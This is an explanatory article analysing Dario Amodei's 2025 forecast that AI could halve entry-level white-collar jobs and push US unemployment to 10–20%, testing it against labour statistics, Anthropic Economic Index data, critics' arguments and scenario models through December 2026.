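# Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could bring 10–20% unemployment

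## What Amodei forecast in May 2025 and how it can be tested

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In an interview published by Axios on 28 May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate much junior office work and push unemployment to levels the United States has seldom seen. His forecast runs to May 2030, so as of December 2026 a little under a third of the forecast period has passed.

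In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen reported Amodei's forecast that AI could destroy half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and make unemployment "spike" to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". They listed technology, finance, law, consulting and other white-collar professions as at risk. Entry-level white-collar jobs are junior office or professional posts, such as first-year analyst, paralegal or junior programmer.

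### Amodei's words and the reporters' words

VandeHei and Allen paraphrased Amodei for both headline figures rather than quoting him directly, and "bloodbath", which gave the column its title, is their own word. In his quoted remarks, Amodei comes closest to giving a figure when he describes a possible future with a cure for cancer, annual growth of 10% and a balanced budget, but in which "20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters called this a "very possible scenario", which is weaker than a prediction.

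Taken literally, that last phrase does not describe an unemployment rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that 59.3% of people aged 16 and over had a job in November 2026. The other 41% or so had no job, most of them because they were retired, studying or caring for a family. Amodei presumably meant 20% of the people who want to work.

Other outlets changed the wording as soon as they picked up the forecast. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, changed "one to five years" to "within five years" and presented the job losses as the cause of the unemployment, whereas VandeHei and Allen had only joined the two with an "and". The difference affects the arithmetic further down.

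### From helping with the work to doing it

VandeHei and Allen described a scenario they credited to "Amodei and others". In it, AI companies keep improving their models, while the government says little and most workers pay little attention. Companies' use of AI shifts from helping people do their jobs towards doing the jobs outright, which Amodei said could happen in "as little as a couple of years or less". Then, "almost overnight", business leaders see the savings. They stop opening new posts or refilling vacant ones, and eventually replace staff with agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own.

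If this account is right, displacement (people losing jobs, or not being offered them, because AI does the work) should appear in hiring well before it appears in layoffs. In a hiring freeze, nobody loses a current job, and the people most affected are those who have yet to get their first one.

Economists call it automation when a technology does a task for a person and augmentation when it helps a person do the task. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, turned this into something countable. They work at Anthropic, and Amodei is one of the co-authors. They used Claude itself to sort conversations with Claude into five patterns:

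- Automation covers "directive" use, where the user hands over the whole task, and the "feedback loop", where the user mostly passes results such as error messages back to the model.
- Augmentation covers "task iteration" (working on a draft together), "learning" (asking for an explanation) and "validation" (asking the model to check work that the user has done).

In conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, they found 57% augmentation and 43% automation, which was the baseline when Amodei spoke. Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* reports that he rounded the split to 60 and 40 on CNN the day after the Axios column and added, "We can see where the trend is going".

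The measure has two weaknesses as a test of his claim. First, if a user asks for a complete memo and then rewrites it, this would look like automation in the data even though the person did part of the work, as Anthropic (2025) acknowledged when it launched its Economic Index. Second, and more seriously, Handa and colleagues left out business customers, although the claim was about AI use in companies.

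To tell which jobs AI can reach, researchers also measure AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or already does. This measure has two main versions. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates what is technically feasible. A task scores 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT) could at least double the speed of the work by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic later built a measure of "observed exposure", which counts a feasible task only if people use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to augmentation, then averages across tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

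The two measures differ on authorising drug refills. Eloundou and colleagues gave this task the full score of 1, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it, so it adds nothing to observed exposure. Neither measure shows whether an employer whose staff use AI for half their tasks will want fewer staff or want the same staff to do more.

### Why he spoke out, and the token tax

Amodei told Axios he was speaking out because the producers of the technology owe the public honesty "about what is coming", and most people at risk are "unaware that this is about to happen". He knew how the warning sounds coming from someone who sells the product, and VandeHei and Allen noted that he had spent that same day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. He answered critics who call the warning hype by asking, "Well, what if they're right?", and argued that the warning alone leaves workers a little better off.

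He worried more about the political effects. He thought democracy depends on the average person having leverage "through creating economic value", and that this leverage would disappear if a large part of the population could no longer contribute.

Amodei suggested one remedy in some detail, a "token tax". (Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models.) Each time an AI company earned money from someone using its model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government for redistribution. Amodei pointed out that this is against his own financial interest. VandeHei and Allen added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as he expects. A 3% tax would raise $1 trillion in a single year only if AI revenue that year reached about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the whole US economy today.

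Amodei also compared AI to a train that nobody can stop but that people can still steer "10 degrees in a different direction". He issued the forecast partly to change what happens, which makes it hard to score. If governments and employers respond and unemployment stays low, his figures will have been wrong, but the warning may still have been useful. VandeHei and Allen doubted that any of the remedies would change the basic picture.

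### The parts that can be checked

| Part | Forecast | A checkable reading | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI wipes out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Junior office and professional employment falls to about half of what it would otherwise have been, mainly because of AI | By May 2030 |
| Unemployment | The rate spikes to 10–20% | The official US rate reaches at least 10%, mainly because of AI | May 2026 to May 2030 |
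| Type of use | AI use in companies tips towards automation | Automation makes up more than half of AI use at work | By about May 2027 |

Each of these readings adds something Amodei did not say. The time window is the clearest part, since one to five years from late May 2025 runs from May 2026 to May 2030. But the time phrase comes at the end of the Axios sentence, so it could apply to both claims or only to the one about unemployment. The table applies it to both, as Morris did. Amodei was less definite about timing in a Fox News interview, quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*, where he said he would not be surprised if "we start to see big effects" between one and five years out. An unemployment rate of 7% and climbing in May 2030 would fit that remark but fall short of the Axios forecast.

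"Could" is a worse problem because it gives no probability. Low unemployment in 2030 would be the outcome Amodei expected if he put the chance of a spike at one in ten, but a serious error if he put it at nine in ten. "Spike" also doesn't specify how long the rate must stay up, so a single month above 10% would count.

VandeHei and Allen don't name a country in the sentence that gives the figures, so the country also has to be inferred. They wrote about the US government, Congress and the American public, so the US unemployment rate is the natural one to use.

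The total number of entry-level white-collar jobs is unknown, so it is unclear how many jobs half of them would be, as the writer Robin Sloan (2025) complained in *What do people do all day?*, posted on the day the column appeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no count of such jobs, and Sloan called the category "doubly fuzzy" because both "entry-level" and "white-collar" are loose terms. His rough guess was that half would be two million jobs, assuming that a tenth of the roughly forty million Americans in professional and related occupations are at entry level.

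### The arithmetic

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. The rate was 4.2% when Amodei made his forecast, the news site VnExpress reported at the time. The US labour force was 170.5 million in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the same rate would now mean about 7.2 million unemployed people.

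A rate of 10% would mean 17.1 million unemployed, or about 10 million more. A rate of 20% would mean 34.1 million, or about 27 million more.

If half of all entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared, nothing else changed, and everyone displaced kept looking for work but found none, unemployment would rise by the most that the job losses could directly cause. For it to reach 10%, the country would have to start with about 20 million entry-level white-collar jobs, so that losing half would put 10 million people out of work. For it to reach 20%, the country would need about 54 million such jobs, which is a third of everyone now in work and well above Sloan's figure of 40 million for professionals of every rank. White-collar work in the broad sense also includes managers, clerks and many sales staff, so 20 million junior posts is conceivable on a generous definition, but 54 million seems implausible.

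Using Sloan's figure of two million job losses instead of 10 million, unemployment would rise from 4.2% to about 5.4%. Amodei's claim about jobs could therefore prove entirely correct while unemployment remained at a level few people would call a crisis.

Anthropic's researchers calculated that unemployment would rise from 4% to 13% if every worker in the tenth of the workforce most exposed to AI lost their job. So even the lower part of Amodei's range would require roughly one in ten workers, including senior staff, to lose their jobs.

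Losing entry-level office jobs would therefore not be enough on its own to raise unemployment as far as Amodei forecast. AI might also displace experienced staff or workers outside offices. Job losses can also spread, because people without wages spend less and other businesses then cut back. Amodei may well have had some of this in mind, but the forecast as Axios printed it does not include it.

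Unemployment can also reach 10% without AI. The US rate doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007–2009. A bad recession before May 2030 could put the rate in Amodei's range for reasons unrelated to his argument, so the criteria in the table require AI to be the main cause.

### How lost jobs can fail to show up as unemployment

Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrow definition, set out in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, people are unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work now. Workers waiting to be recalled from a layoff count as unemployed even if they haven't looked for work. Any paid work during the survey week makes a person employed, so a paralegal who loses her job and drives for a delivery firm one afternoon a week counts as employed. A graduate who stops applying for jobs and goes back to university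 is outside the labour force, and so is a 62-year-old accountant who retires early after his firm cuts his job.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let $L$ be the labour force, $U_0$ the number already unemployed and $D$ the number of people displaced. If a share $r$ of them find other work and a share $x$ stop looking, the unemployment rate becomes

$$u = \frac{U_0 + (1 - r - x)\,D}{L - xD}$$

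The earlier calculations set both $r$ and $x$ to zero. If, for illustration, half of displaced workers instead found other jobs and another fifth stopped looking, losing ten million jobs would raise the unemployment rate from 4.2% to about 6%. Reaching 10% would take about 31 million lost jobs.

Slower hiring is even harder to detect. Young people looking for their first job count as unemployed, but they have no previous occupation on record, so researchers cannot easily connect them with the office jobs they might otherwise have got. Many young people who are not hired are never counted as unemployed. Anthropic noted that they may stay in their current jobs, take different ones or return to school.

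Other forces can also hide job losses. Axios' follow-up that same week, *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people*, pointed to the retirement of baby boomers and limits on immigration. Both shrink the supply of workers, so employers could cut many junior jobs and still have trouble filling others.

The Bureau tracks some of the people whom the headline rate leaves out. In November 2026, 5.5 million Americans outside the labour force wanted a job. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise that month's rate from 4.0% to about 7%. Only 328,000 were "discouraged workers", people who had looked for work within the past year but had stopped because they believed there was none for them. If AI were causing many people to stop looking for work, the number of discouraged workers is one of the figures that should rise.

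## What Amodei said later and what his critics argue

Amodei kept repeating his forecast until January 2026. In his main statements since then, he has still warned that AI may destroy jobs but has given no figure or date. He has not retracted what he told Axios.

### September 2025 to January 2026

In September 2025 Amodei spoke at Axios' AI+ Summit in Washington. Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* reports that he again said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The reporters specified US jobs this time but left out the 10–20% range and the time window, writing only that AI could send unemployment "soaring". They summarised the May and September interviews in one sentence, so the vaguer wording may be theirs and not his.

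Two months later, Amodei explained the forecast on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said AI models are "already quite good at" much of what entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial professionals do, and he worried that the effect would be broad and faster than with earlier technologies. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* includes these remarks with the original figures and time frame, but credits them only to "a recent interview". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, dates his comments on those professions to *60 Minutes* in November 2025. Amodei also included the condition "without intervention", so he was describing what would happen if nobody acted.

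Amodei repeated the prediction in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in a long essay. Fortune (2026) reported it as 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and headlines focused on that figure rather than the unemployment rate. Counting the five years from January 2026 would move the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031.

Amodei (2026) hedged his claims about all the risks he discussed in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". The essay is about "powerful AI", which he defined as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

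### "A general labor substitute for humans"

Amodei argued in the essay that workers displaced by AI may not be able to move into other kinds of work, because AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and does not replace just one kind of job. His argument challenges the usual answer to fears about automation, which is that displaced workers can find other work, as they could in shops and offices when machines took over factory work.

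Amodei's case rests partly on AI getting better at finance, consulting, law and programming all at once. As the Miami Herald pointed out, a junior who loses a job in one of these fields has no obvious field to switch to. Lichtenberg summarises Amodei's fear as displacement that starts at the lower skill levels and climbs, perhaps leaving a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages. If so, retraining for a harder job would only delay the loss of work. People have usually moved to tasks that machines do badly, but AI developers look for those weaknesses and train the next model to remove them.

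This argument is about office work, but much work happens outside offices. *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists plumbers, police officers, flight attendants and health aides as workers whose jobs are safe even if AI gets dramatically better. A displaced paralegal could in principle become a health aide, though probably not quickly or for the same pay.

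ITIF also argues that the scale is manageable. It puts entry-level white-collar jobs at less than 15% of the US labour force, and the loss from halving them over five years at roughly 2.6 million jobs. Those two numbers agree only if the second is a yearly figure. 15% of the labour force of 170.5 million is about 25.6 million jobs, half of that is 12.8 million, and a fifth of that is 2.6 million. If all 12.8 million people kept looking for work and found none, unemployment would rise from 4.2% to 11.7%, which is within Amodei's range. If half of them found other jobs and a fifth gave up looking, it would reach about 6.5%. ITIF's upper figure for the number of junior jobs therefore supports Amodei's forecast more than Sloan's guess of four million does, and most of the dispute is about how many people would find other work.

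### May 2026: Jevons and Amdahl

On 5 May 2026, Amodei appeared with JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Amodei's tone had changed markedly and that he did not repeat the forecast's figures or time frame. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10% expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. He credited the argument to the economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

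He was combining two ideas. Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If a share $a$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly, the whole job gets done 10 times faster, which is Amodei's number. If AI does its part only 10 times faster than a person, the whole job gets done about 5 times faster. However fast AI becomes, the tenth that a person still does limits the speed of the whole job, which makes that person valuable.

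The Jevons paradox is named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that as steam engines needed less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal in total, because steam power had become cheap enough to use for more things. Slok expects AI to make legal, consulting and financial services cheaper in the same way, so that customers buy more of them and the firms hire.

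### What the Jevons argument needs

If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays level only if customers buy ten times as much. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, $e$, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At $e = 1$, a price cut raises the quantity sold just enough to leave total spending unchanged.

Suppose the price falls tenfold along with the labour needed, and $e$ stays constant. Customers then buy $10^e$ times as much, each worker supplies ten times as much, and employment is multiplied by

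$$\frac{10^e}{10} = 10^{\,e-1}$$

| Elasticity $e$ | Quantity sold, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 50% |
| 1 | 10 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316% |

At an elasticity of about 0.7, half the jobs disappear, which is the loss Amodei forecast for entry-level posts. Fairly ordinary numbers can therefore support either side of the argument. Demand for software may well grow enormously as it gets cheaper, but a company that must file one set of audited accounts a year will not buy more because the price has dropped.

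The calculation also favors the optimists because it assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. AI costs money to run, and firms may keep some of the gain as profit. If the price only halves while each worker still produces ten times as much, employment falls to 20% of its old level at $e = 1$, and keeping it steady would require an elasticity of about 3.3.

The formula also doesn't show who keeps the remaining work. If the tenth of legal work left to humans is judgement and dealing with clients, partners will do it. Lichtenberg makes this point about first-year associates, whose document review AI takes over. A profession can keep its total headcount and still stop hiring beginners. That would eventually hurt employers. The attorney Emily Galvin-Almanza wrote in a reply to Amodei, quoted by the Miami Herald, that firms that don't hire juniors now will lack experienced people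 in five or ten years. But each firm can hope to hire people whom other firms have trained.

The bottleneck described by Amdahl's law preserves jobs only while part of the work still needs people. At 99% automation, each worker produces 100 times as much, and at an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls to a tenth of its earlier level. At 100%, the bottleneck and the job both disappear. The May argument depends on some work continuing to need people, but in January Amodei had argued that developers would keep shrinking that share.

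He also cautioned that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining a system more than usual could bring a "big disruption". Customers need time to find uses for cheaper services, and workers need time to retrain, so demand responds less in the first year or two than it does later. Even where Jevons is right in the long run, employment could drop before it recovers, and a temporary drop could be enough to cause the unemployment spike Amodei forecast.

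Amodei also said that companies can either do the same work with fewer resources or do more with the resources they have. Dimon was more confident that the economy would create new jobs, but both men endorsed some form of wage support and government-funded retraining. Dimon's model was the help offered to workers after the North American Free Trade Agreement, though he admitted that this help had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

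### June to December 2026

A month later, Amodei sounded more pessimistic again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) saw "a decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone does, and wrote that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He gave no percentage or date, but "enduring" job loss goes further than the Axios forecast of a spike in unemployment, which could be temporary.

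In a footnote, Amodei took back some of what he had said beside Dimon. He wrote that the pace of AI may overwhelm "the usual adaptive mechanisms", and he named the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith had applied comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory, to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. Smith argued that even if AI does everything better than people, computing power is limited, so it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to humans. He claimed only that this makes plentiful, well-paid human work possible. Amodei's reply is about timing, so he could be right about the years before the economy settles even if Smith is right about where it ends up.

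The essay's remedies are broader than the token tax proposed in 2025. To slow job losses, Amodei proposed wage insurance (paying people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job), tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add long-term income support such as a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

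In late July, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still reported that Amodei had walked back his prediction. That fits what Amodei said in May but not the June essay.

Amodei published essays in September and on 30 November calling for slower AI development, mainly on safety grounds. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. On 6 December he posted on X that the US industry should pause development only as part of a global move that included China, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). In the same statement, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he said that risks to employment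 may limit how fast the United States can deploy AI (that is, introduce it into workplaces), but he again gave no figures. If employers or governments did slow deployment for this reason, the job losses he forecast would come later or not at all, even if he is right about what AI can do.

### Huang and Altman

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has been Amodei's most persistent opponent. At VivaTech in Paris in June 2025, he said he "pretty much" disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Thubron reported in *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* that Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI is so scary, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it, and that "everyone will lose their jobs".

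Anthropic replied that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI". A spokesperson said Amodei wanted a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic, and stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs. Huang had also misstated the forecast, which concerned half of entry-level white-collar jobs, not everyone's jobs.

Jensen Huang's later arguments were better. In an interview in the week before 2 May 2026, he called the claim that AI will eliminate 50% of entry-level jobs "ridiculous" and said, without naming anyone, that some chief executives "adopt a God complex". Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reports his reasoning that frightening graduates away from software engineering would do harm if the country turns out to need more engineers. Amodei assumes that a warning leaves workers a little better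 off even if it proves wrong, but Huang's example shows how it could leave them worse off.

Huang also said that doomsayers treat demand for code as fixed at a billion lines a day when the world needs a trillion. Taken literally, that thousandfold increase would keep every programmer employed even if each became a thousand times as productive, but Huang was expressing faith that demand is very elastic rather than estimating it.

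In July 2026, at an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Huang said that the story of AI destroying jobs is "exactly backwards". He argued that a job's purpose involves many tasks, and that AI can take over some of them while leaving the purpose in place. His example was radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Huang's explanation is that hospitals had a backlog of patients, so reading scans faster let them treat more people.

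Radiology is good evidence against predicting that a profession will end because a machine is good at one of its tasks, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast. The figures stop in 2022, before the current generation of AI, and they describe qualified specialists. A hospital or law firm can keep its purpose while employing fewer trainees. Huang conceded in January 2026 that some jobs would disappear.

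Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once warned that even chief executives' jobs were not safe from AI. In May 2026 he said that AI would not bring a global "jobs apocalypse". That is compatible with much of Amodei's forecast, since 10% unemployment in one country would be a severe recession, not a global apocalypse.

### An economist's objection

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Neil Thompson think that counting lost jobs misses much of what AI will do. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they argue that it will change the value of expertise. When a machine takes over the simple tasks in a job, the remaining work requires more skill, so pay tends to rise and fewer people qualify. When it takes over the difficult tasks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

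A junior lawyer's prospects depend on which tasks AI takes over. If AI reviews the documents, the firm still needs experienced lawyers but has little for a beginner to do. If it supplies the legal judgement instead, beginners may find plenty of work but at lower wages, which the unemployment rate would not show. Autor and Thompson do not rule out Amodei's forecast, since their scenarios range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

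Other economists doubt that AI will do enough to cause such upheaval. Fortune (2026) calls the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu the most prominent AI sceptic in the field, and his models yield far smaller productivity gains than those of Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson. If Acemoglu is right about the whole economy, few occupations will be 90% automated by 2030. Programming looks like an early exception, since AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026, according to Amodei. Economists in general have become less dismissive, judging by the title of The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026).

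### The question of motive

All three chief executives have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so Huang loses if fear of unemployment leads to taxes or slower adoption. Altman and Amodei sell AI models, and both companies were preparing share listings when the two men changed their tone in May 2026. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays Business Insider's explanation that the listings prompted the change. Lichtenberg had already suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind because of the evidence or found the "bloodbath" talk too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

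Amodei's June essay was a strange thing to publish five months before Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 if he had been softening his message for investors. In it, he told them that lasting job loss might be an inherent effect of the product and that companies like his might have to pay for it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the essay, set out a plan for responding to unemployment of 10% or more and pledged $350 million for research and fellowships. In September, two months before the listing, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

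The charge does have something left in it. Amodei has given no figure since January, and nobody can catch out a warning without numbers.

But an alarming forecast can also attract investors. In *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, Scherer (2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement for the listing, in which the company values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. He takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks its technology could do nearly all of that work, though the passage he quotes is about making those workers more productive. The more of the work investors expect AI to take over, the more they should pay for the shares. Self-interest could therefore explain both the original warning and the softer version, but that doesn't show whether either is true.

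Peter McCrory, one of Amodei's critics, is head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had not materially raised US unemployment and that he did not expect it to within a year.

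## What Anthropic's usage data and scenarios show

McCrory based that judgement on about 18 months of Anthropic's research, much of which draws on records of how people use Claude. These records can show people handing tasks to AI well before job losses appear in official statistics. But they cover only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic's chief executive made the forecast.

### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

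Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index since February 2025. The Index uses O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks that make up around 800 occupations. Anthropic samples conversations, and Claude matches each one to an O*NET task and labels the conversation as automation or augmentation. For the March 2026 report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in February (Anthropic, 2026).

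The Index counts tasks, not workers. If a tenant asks Claude to check a lease, the conversation may count towards a lawyer's task although no lawyer took part. Anthropic (2026) explained in January that the newer measures come from asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts, so Claude's judgement also affects the figures.

Anthropic reports use of Claude.ai, its consumer chat product, separately from use of its application programming interface (API). Businesses and developers use the API to let their own software send requests to Claude.

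| Report | Conversations from | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 43% automation, 57% augmentation | Not covered |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | About 50% automation | 77% automation |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% augmentation | Mostly automation |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 53% augmentation | Automation sharply lower than in November |

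The API figure of 77% comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report, and the trade news site PPC Land gives the two Claude.ai figures for 2026. In its latest report, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked at what Claude produces and how much it decides by itself, rather than giving an overall split in the main text.

### Has use tipped towards automation?

On Claude.ai, automation rose from 43% to about half of conversations during 2025, but augmentation has since made up slightly more than half. These figures are a poor test of Amodei's claim because fewer than half of the conversations are about work. In February 2026, 42% were personal and 12% were coursework.

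Amodei was talking about companies, so the API is closer to what he meant. Automation made up 77% of business use there when Anthropic first published a figure, less than four months after the Axios column, so his claim may have been true of the API when he made it. The API lends itself to automation, since a program can send Claude ten thousand invoices to process without any back-and-forth. There is no earlier figure to show whether businesses had moved towards automation or had used the API that way from the start.

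PPC Land attributes the sharp fall in API automation by February 2026 to the way the Index classifies workflows. That is plausible, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had come to account for a large share of API traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests that are each labeled separately. If so, the fall is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast than it seems.

Anthropic also found coding tasks shifting from Claude.ai, where people tend to work alongside the model, to more automated workflows in the API. This shift can make overall use more automated even if the balance between automated and collaborative use within each product stays the same. The amount of human input for the same task can vary widely by product. According to Anthropic, the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces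 one contains a single human prompt.

On balance the evidence favours Amodei on the type of use, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a job as a result.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

In March 2026 Anthropic published a study by two of its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, that looked for the job losses Amodei had forecast. Their measure, observed exposure, counts only the tasks people already use Claude for at work. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75% of their tasks covered, compared with 67% for data entry workers. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no exposure at all. Across computing and mathematical jobs, Claude covered 33% of tasks, though a language model could in theory speed up 94%.

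Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with no exposure, and measured how the gap had changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A recession that hit everyone equally would not change the gap, so a widening gap would suggest that AI was a cause. They found a small increase in unemployment for the exposed group, but could not distinguish it from zero.

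The researchers estimate that their method would detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. In a quarter of the US labour force, that is roughly 430,000 people, whereas unemployment of 10% would require about 10 million more unemployed. The study could therefore detect a white-collar slump long before unemployment reached Amodei's range, but it would probably miss a hiring freeze.

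To measure hiring directly, they counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate at which these workers entered highly exposed occupations averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while the rate for unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop among workers over 25. A Stanford study of payroll records found a similar pattern, but a review of such research from the think tank Brookings called the evidence inconclusive and said it was premature to claim that particular groups of workers had been harmed.

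Even if the 14% drop is real, it is far from what Amodei forecast. If people stay in junior posts as long as before, a lasting 14% drop in the number entering each year would eventually leave 14% fewer people in those posts. To halve the posts through slower hiring alone, hiring would have to fall by half and stay there for several years.

### McCrory's July 2026 analysis

McCrory repeated the unemployment comparison with newer data in an essay posted on X in July 2026. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude. McCrory also noted that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had weakened over the past year. That weakness is hard to separate from the post-pandemic slowdown and tighter monetary policy, according to the summary in Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet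 moved the US labour market* (2026).

McCrory attributes the calm to AI's still uneven abilities. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, so a person still has to do some of the work in every job. This is a good argument against whole occupations disappearing soon, but an employer can cut jobs without automating every task in them. If AI does half the work of a team of ten paralegals, the firm may decide it needs only six.

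He also pointed out that people who have used Claude for six months or more get better results, which he would not expect "if AI was good enough on its own". Anthropic acknowledged that this pattern may also arise because people who got little from Claude stopped using it and so dropped out of the comparison.

Lichtenberg called the essay a "data-driven rebuttal" of Amodei and concluded that it undermines the size and timing of his original forecast, though he added that McCrory had not proved Amodei wrong outright. The conclusion about timing goes too far. The period in which Amodei expected unemployment to spike began in May 2026, two months before the essay. Even if McCrory is right that AI will not noticeably raise unemployment within a year, nearly three years of that period will remain. Unemployment doubled in less time than that around the recession of 2007–2009.

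The data count against one part of Amodei's account. Eight months after he told *60 Minutes* that AI was already good at much junior office work, unemployment among exposed workers had not risen relative to other workers. Employers evidently do not replace people as soon as a model can do much of their work, so the "almost overnight" shift described in the Axios column either has not started or is happening more slowly.

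### Three scenarios for 2030

McCrory also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper in which unemployment does reach Amodei's range. The paper, published by the Anthropic Institute in September, models the US economy up to the start of 2030. It divides workers into those in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment) and everyone else.

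In the model, AI takes over some cognitive tasks, so employers need fewer people for them. Pay in cognitive occupations falls only gradually, so employers also cut jobs. The displaced workers look for work mostly in other occupations, where demand is growing but they are at a disadvantage. Unemployment rises when workers lose cognitive jobs faster than they find work in other occupations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
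|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Change in cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

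Without AI, the overall unemployment rate in the model would be 3.8%. Only the extreme scenario falls within the 10–20% range, near the bottom. At today's employment levels, that scenario would mean losing about 22 million cognitive jobs, compared with 4 million in the substantial scenario and half a million in the modest one. About 14 million of those losses would add to unemployment, and the rest correspond to people who have found work in other occupations.

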